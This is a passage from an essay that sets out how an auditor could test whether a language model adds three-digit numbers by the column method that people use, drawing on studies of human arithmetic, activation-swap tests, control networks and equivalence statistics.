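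An audit of arithmetic or memory doesn't require asking about weapons or testing a model without its safeguards, so some of the risks Charnock and colleagues discuss hardly apply. But the activations for a harmless sum can reveal as much about a model's architecture as those for a dangerous question. Casper and colleagues warn that even seemingly safe information, such as the products of weights and activations, may let someone reconstruct the weights. They suggest a process in which developers can object to particular requests and someone else decides.

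They also point out that companies already trust their employees with these secrets and regularly try to hire each other's researchers. An auditor bound by a contract may be less likely to pass on know-how than an employee who moves to a competitor. This is a reasonable argument for admitting a few auditors under strict conditions, but not for giving the public the same access.

In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways than direct access to source code to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It may often be true of performance, since you can find out how many sums a model gets right by giving it sums. But testing inputs and outputs can't establish strong equivalence, which isn't a matter of performance.

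### What audit rules ask for

None of the rules that Casper et al. and Charnock et al. discuss calls for evidence that a system reaches its answers the way people do. New York City requires bias audits of automated tools for hiring decisions. EU law may entitle people harmed by an automated decision to an explanation. Under the Code of Practice, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, mainly for assessing serious risks.

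The closest idea is the principle of explanation accuracy in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report on explanations of AI decisions. Under this principle, an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process. Suppose the explanation for a refused loan is the applicant's income. An auditor could test this by changing how the bank's system represents income and seeing whether the decision changes. A process audit needs the same kind of test, but it would compare the system with a loan officer rather than with its own explanation.

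Even where rules require access, it may not be deep enough for a process audit. Charnock and colleagues think that black-box access with minimal information currently meets "best practice", one of the Code's standards for "appropriate" access, while white-box access corresponds to "more innovative" processes. A company could therefore meet the lower standard without showing an auditor any of the system's activations. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists white-box access as open to developers and possibly to second parties, but not to independent third parties. It also gives examples of outside audits that found problems with much less access. Those auditors were looking for harm, which they could often find in a system's decisions without knowing what algorithm had produced them.

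## How an audit could test strong equivalence

Multi-digit addition is a convenient task for testing strong equivalence because its steps are easy to write down and psychologists have spent decades studying how people do it. The hypothetical audit below draws on real studies, but the figures in its worked calculations are invented.

### Fixing the claim

"The model adds the way people do" is too vague to test. Before collecting any data, the auditor has to say which sums, which people, which steps and which basic operations the claim covers. For example:

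> When the model answers immediately, without tools or written working, it adds two three-digit numbers by the column method, as adults who use that method do in their heads.

To add 368 and 287 by the column method, a person starts on the right with 8 + 7 = 15, writes 5 and carries 1. Next, 6 + 8 + 1 = 15, so they write 5 and carry 1 again. Finally, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 655.

The basic operations are recalling the sum of two digits, holding a carry until the next column, adding it in, and recording a digit. The claim doesn't cover the steps within these operations, so it leaves open how a person or a network gets 15 from 8 and 7. It does cover one feature of the functional architecture, a small memory that holds the carry and that other tasks can disturb. Without that feature, the audit would test only for a shared algorithm.

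Some of the tests change the model's activations, so the auditor needs a model with public weights or a developer who will run the tests.

### How people add

Adults rarely remember the answer to a multi-digit sum, so they work it out, and they do so in many ways. Ashkenazi and Najjar (2018), in *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, gave 48 students two-digit sums such as 59 + 63, asked after each one how they had solved it, and sorted the replies into 13 strategies. The most common was to add the units (9 + 3 = 12), add the tens (50 + 60 = 110) and combine the two. Other strategies were to round one number up and correct afterwards (60 + 63 − 1), or to picture the numbers one above the other, as on paper.

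The students' choice of strategy depended on whether adding the units produced a carry, which made the sum harder. On sums without a carry, students used the most common strategy 74% of the time. On sums with one, students with low mathematical anxiety used it 50% of the time and students with high anxiety 27%. Students rounded the second number up on 1% of the sums without a carry and 12% of the sums with one.

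Ashkenazi and Najjar call the most common strategy "columnar retrieval", but it differs slightly from the school method because someone who combines 12 and 110 doesn't have to carry a 1 into the tens column. A student who did carry might describe the steps similarly, so we can't tell from these reports which procedure the student used.

Eye movements give some independent evidence. Goettfried and Zamarian (2025), in *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, review a study in which young and older adults added three-digit numbers, starting from either the units or the hundreds. People looked longer at whichever digits they started from. They started from the units more often as the number of carries rose, although that method was typically slower. Older adults adjusted their choice of method less than young adults did.

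Carrying makes addition harder for nearly everyone. *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic* cites evidence of this in children, adolescents, and younger and older adults. In Ashkenazi and Najjar's study, carrying from the units column raised the average time from 5.1 to 6.9 seconds in the low-anxiety group and from 7.0 to 10.9 seconds in the high-anxiety group.

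The difficulty has at least two parts. One depends on whether there is a carry, and the other on the sum of the units, so 8 + 9 may be harder than 5 + 6 although both produce a carry. *Categorical and continuous* linked the two parts to different brain areas.

Imbo, De Rammelaere and Vandierendonck (2005), in *New Insights in the Role of Working Memory*, report that people take longer and make more errors when a sum has more carries, and also when the value carried is larger. (In 175 + 261 + 182, the tens digits add up to 21, so 2 is carried.) In most of the studies they review, extra carries hurt performance more when people had to do something else at the same time, such as judging whether tones were high or low. The usual explanation is that people sometimes forget the carry before they can use it.

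Other differences come from language and training. *Decade effects in mental addition* (Neth and Payne, 2025) cites a study showing that Basque speakers, whose word for 35 means "twenty and fifteen", add 20 + 15 faster than 25 + 10, even when the numbers are written as numerals. Chinese abacus experts make mistakes that correspond to misplaced beads on an imagined abacus.

There is therefore no single human method for a machine to match. The human reference model has to include a set of procedures and how often each group of people uses each one on each type of sum. A machine could match people by using one of these procedures, or by switching between them in the same circumstances as people do. The claim above is about one procedure, working in columns, so the auditor needs a group of people who use it. The auditor could identify them from their reports and eye movements on one set of sums,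 then compare them with the machine on a different set.

### Rival procedures

The auditor writes each procedure as a program, including the ways it can go wrong. Three of the procedures below come from people. In the fourth, which I'll call estimated carries, the solver works from the left and estimates whether the remaining digits will produce a carry.

| Procedure | Steps for 368 + 287 | Likely wrong answers | Which is harder, 368 + 287 or 368 + 231? |
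|---|---|---|---|
| Columns | 15, carry 1; 15, carry 1; 6 | 645 or 555, from a lost carry | 368 + 287, which has two carries |
| Partial sums | 500, 140 and 15, then 655 | 645 or 555, from a lost part | 368 + 287 |
| Rounding | 370 + 287 = 657, then 655 | 657 or 659, from a bad correction | Little difference |
| Estimated carries | 68 + 87 is well over 100, so the first digit is 6, and so on | Few for this sum | 368 + 231, where 68 + 31 is just below 100 |

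The second sum, 368 + 231 = 599, is especially useful because it has no carries. It should be easy for someone adding column by column, but a solver that estimates carries may wrongly decide that 68 + 31 reaches 100 and answer 699.

Some language models seem to have trouble with close calls like this. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an earlier finding that errors in ten-digit addition cluster where the lower digits almost trigger a carry, or only just do, and are rare elsewhere. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) proposes that a model works from left to right and has a fixed probability of making a mistake at each close call. This proposal often matched the errors that real models made on sums with 15 close calls. If the probability were 2% (an invented figure), a model would get 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, of such sums right.

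The auditor also has to check that the human programs match how people add. Neth and Payne asked 21 students to add lists of single digits in their heads. On average, the students took 1.30 seconds for an addition that crossed a round number, such as 15 + 6, 0.94 seconds for one that stopped short of a round number, such as 15 + 4, and 0.82 seconds for one that landed on a round number, such as 15 + 5. A simple column program would take longer on 15 + 5 than on 15 + 4 because it has to carry. If people who add three-digit numbers in columns show the same pattern as the students, the auditor will have to give the program a faster way of recalling pairs that make 10.

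The method that LeGris and colleagues used to find the rules behind wrong answers could also find more rivals. An exhaustive search of over 16 million single-line changes to the correct programs explained only about half as many of people's errors as their method did. An auditor who allows only one fault per program may therefore miss many human mistakes. The auditor should add new rivals before seeing the test data, since it is easy to write a program that fits errors one has already seen.

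### Predictions about errors, effort and notation

A wrong answer can fit several procedures. An answer of 645, for example, could come from a lost carry, a lost part of a partial sum, or a bad estimate. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Lost carries could produce that pattern, but so could any process that handles each digit separately and occasionally gets one wrong.

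The auditor therefore has to check whether the wrong answers are too high or too low, and which sums they occur in. Losing a carry makes the answer too low, while misjudging a close call can make it too high or too low. Some errors may fit none of the rivals. *Close enough?* found that when two small Qwen models did multiplication, their wrong tens digits were 12.7 times more likely to be off by an even number than by an odd one, whereas losing a carry of 1 would make a digit off by an odd number.

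A carry effect alone is weak evidence for the column method. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) trained networks on addition and tested them on 20-digit sums. Almost all the failures involved at least three carries, including two in a row, but further carries made no difference. People tend to do worse with each additional carry. The auditor should therefore compare how accuracy changes from zero to one to two carries, not just check whether it falls.

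Time can't measure the model's effort, because a forward pass takes the same number of steps for every sum. The auditor could instead use the model's error rate and the probability it assigns to the correct answer. This assumes the model is less accurate or less certain on harder sums, an assumption the auditor should state in advance and check on the control systems.

The next test changes how the numbers are written. Most people would recognise 368 and "3 6 8" as the same number and use the same procedure for both, but a language model may split them into different tokens. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found no clear relationship between a model's errors and the number of carries, but the errors changed with how the software split the digits into tokens. With one way of splitting them, the model always got the fourth digit wrong in a certain class of sums. If an audited model showed a pattern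 like this and people didn't, that would be evidence against a shared procedure. But the spacing might only have made the digits harder to read, so the auditor should also check that the model can copy the numbers correctly.

To test the memory part of the claim, the auditor asks people and the model to remember a list of letters while they add. If the carry is held in a small memory that also holds the letters, the list should impair addition more for sums with two carries than for sums with none. A model that can attend to the letters at any time may not show this effect.

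### Altering a carry

If the model works column by column, its activations should contain a carry from the units to the tens, and changing that carry should change the answer predictably. The auditor looks for the carry with a simple probe, then runs a swap test, and applies the safeguards described earlier to avoid fitting an algorithm that the model doesn't use.

Suppose the auditor runs the model on 368 + 287, which has a carry from the units, and saves the activations that seem to represent the carry. The auditor then runs the model on 368 + 231 and inserts the saved activations.

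With the column method, the tens become 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. That gives a 0 and a new carry, so the hundreds become 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and the answer changes from 599 to 609. With estimated carries, the solver estimates each carry separately, using the original digits. The inserted carry therefore changes the tens to 0 but leaves the hundreds at 5, and the answer is 509. If the activations held the whole answer to the first sum, the model would output 655.

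An answer of 599 would mean that the swap had no effect. The model might not use a carry, or the auditor might have copied the wrong activations. An answer of 509 would be much more informative, because few other explanations would account for such an odd result.

Nobody can do this to a person's brain, but the auditor can do something similar on paper. The auditor would give people a half-finished sum with a false carry written above the tens column and ask them to complete it. Those who use columns and don't notice the false carry should also answer 609. That answer would only confirm that they follow a written carry, so it is weaker evidence about what they do in their heads.

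### Control systems

The first control is a second group of column users, whose match with the first group sets the ceiling for the machine.

The next control is a small network that the auditor has built to add in columns, with a carry memory that sometimes fails. It should pass. If it doesn't, the tests are too strict or can't detect this procedure.

The last control is a network built to use estimated carries, which should fail the audit. The auditor should make this network as humanlike as possible on the surface, because a binary adder that never makes a mistake would be too easy to reject. One way is to train it on process measures, as in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, by penalising the squared gap between the model's average on each measure and people's average. The auditor would then have to check that the network still estimates its carries.

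An audit that can't tell these two networks apart has failed, and its verdict on the audited model is worthless, even if that verdict happens to be right. It would also help if the person analysing the results didn't know which system was which. (Success on the controls doesn't guarantee success on a large language model, where a carry may be much harder to find than in a network built for the purpose.)

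### Testing for sameness

The auditor now has to decide whether the model's carry effect is close enough to people's. The carry effect is the fall in accuracy between sums with no carries and sums with two. Suppose it is 7 percentage points for people and 8 for the model, a difference of 1 point. All figures in this calculation are invented.

If the observed difference is 1 point and its standard error is 2 points, the test statistic in an ordinary significance test is 1/2 = 0.5. This is far below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the difference isn't significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.9 to 4.9 points, so the true difference could easily be 4 points.

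An equivalence test requires the auditor to set a margin in advance. Ashkenazi and Najjar's two groups give a rough guide. A carry from the units reduced accuracy by 8 points in one group and 6 in the other, so groups of people can differ by about 2 points. Suppose the auditor chooses a margin of 3 points. The test consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference below −3 and the other to rule out a difference above 3. Each result has to exceed 1.645:

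(1 + 3) / 2 = 2.0 and (3 − 1) / 2 = 1.0.

The second result is too small, so the auditor can't conclude that the costs are equivalent. With more data, the standard error might fall to 1 point:

(1 + 3) / 1 = 4.0 and (3 − 1) / 1 = 2.0.

Both results now exceed 1.645, so the carry effects are equivalent within the margin. With a standard error of 0.3 points, the 1-point difference would be statistically significant (1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3), but the effects would still be equivalent because the difference is too small to matter.

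To get a standard error of 1 point, the auditor needs about 6,400 answers to each kind of sum from people and the same number from the model, assuming accuracy is around 80% and all answers are independent. With 24 sums of each kind per person, that means about 267 people. The real number would probably be higher, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

The margin strongly affects the result. With a margin of 10 points, almost any competent model would pass. The auditor should therefore justify the margin by how much people differ from one another, and publish it before testing the model.

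### Comparing rival procedures

Equivalence tests show whether the system's result on a measure is close to people's, but the auditor also needs to know which procedure best explains the errors. For that, the auditor can use a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses.

As an invented example, suppose that the column program makes 90% of its errors by losing a carry, which gives an answer that is too low, and 10% by adding a carry that isn't there. The program that estimates carries is equally likely to go wrong in either direction. The audited model makes 20 errors, of which 16 are too low and 4 are too high. The likelihood ratio is

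(0.9¹⁶ × 0.1⁴) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 19.

The errors are about 19 times as probable under the column program as under the other one. That is fairly strong evidence for the column program over the other, but it doesn't show that the column program is right, because a likelihood ratio only compares the programs being tested. A third program that made 80% of its errors in the low direction would make the observed errors about 2.4 times as probable as the column program does.

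The calculation also assumes that the 20 errors are independent. Suppose the model made only 5 different errors and the auditor ran each sum 4 times, getting the same wrong answer every time. There are then really only 5 observations, 4 too low and 1 too high:

(0.9⁴ × 0.1) / 0.5⁵ ≈ 2.1.

The evidence has shrunk from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

The same problem arises when an auditor combines different measures. The auditor might get a ratio of 19 from the direction of the errors and another 19 from which digit was wrong, then multiply them to get about 360. But if the same lost carries produced both results, the second adds little or nothing. The auditor should multiply the ratios only if the results are independent under each hypothesis. Otherwise, it is better to calculate a single ratio from each program's predictions of whole answers.

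### The verdicts

The auditor should decide before the audit what each pattern of results would mean.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The audit rejects the column network or passes the network that estimates carries | No verdict on the model, whatever it scored |
| The two groups of people differ by more than the margin | No verdict until the auditor has a better-defined group |
| The data can't rule out differences either inside or outside the margin | No verdict on that measure without more data |
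| The model's carry cost is clearly outside the margin, or its errors strongly favour a rival | Evidence against the column claim, as far as the measures track the steps |
| Errors and carry costs match, but the auditor can't change activations | The behaviour fits columns, but the algorithm remains untested |
| Behaviour matches, but inserting a carry has no effect | No verdict on the algorithm, because the auditor may have missed the carry |
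| Behaviour matches, but inserting a carry reliably gives answers like 509 | The model matches people's behaviour but doesn't use their algorithm |
| Behaviour and altered carries match, but remembering letters affects only people | Partial match, with the same algorithm at this level of detail and a different functional architecture |
| The model uses columns on sums where most people switch to rounding | Partial match with column users, but not with people in general |
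| The results fit none of the procedures | The column claim fails, and the model's procedure is unknown |
| Everything matches, and the controls come out as they should | The claim of strong equivalence has survived, for these people, these sums and these basic operations |

Even the last verdict is provisional, because someone might later think of a procedure that fits all the results equally well.

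### Does the level of detail decide the outcome?

A critic could say that the auditor determines the result by choosing how much detail to use in describing the steps. If the claim were only that the model combines the hundreds, tens and units, all four procedures would pass. If the claim specified which brain cells become active when a person recalls that 8 + 7 = 15, no language model would pass, and another person might not either.

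The objection is partly right, since two auditors who choose different levels can reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. But they would be testing different claims, and each auditor should state which claim they tested. Publishing the level in advance would at least stop an auditor from adjusting it to get a preferred result. The auditor could also report the finest level at which the model still matches people, which would be more informative than a pass or fail.

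Evidence about people also limits which operations an auditor can treat as basic. The claim treats recalling 8 + 7 = 15 as one operation, but Neth and Payne cite findings that even adults often split such sums at 10, for example by adding 2 to 8 and then adding the remaining 5. For those people, the basic operation is smaller than the claim says. Response times can help show which method people use, because in *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, people who were told which strategy to use were faster when recalling an answer than when splitting the sum or counting. If the column users took as long over 8 + 7 as people who had been told to split it, the auditor would have to revise the list of operations before testing the machine.

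### Is failure certain from the start?

If Richardson and colleagues are right that transformers and brains are unlikely to share an algorithm, an auditor could predict, without running any tests, that a transformer would fail.

A network with different hardware from the brain's could still pass, because it could in principle imitate a small, unreliable carry memory on top of its own machinery. The column network in the controls is designed to do this and can pass. It would pass only at the chosen level of comparison, though, because the operations underneath the imitation differ from the brain's.

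The critic is probably right about the overall verdict for current language models. These models have access to earlier text, which makes a humanlike memory limit unlikely, and the studies of addition described earlier found no column method in models that answer immediately. If the auditor only wants to know whether such a model is strongly equivalent to a person, the memory test alone might be enough. The other tests are worth running if the auditor also wants to know whether the model uses the same algorithm as a person, since a model could fail the memory test and still carry from column to column.
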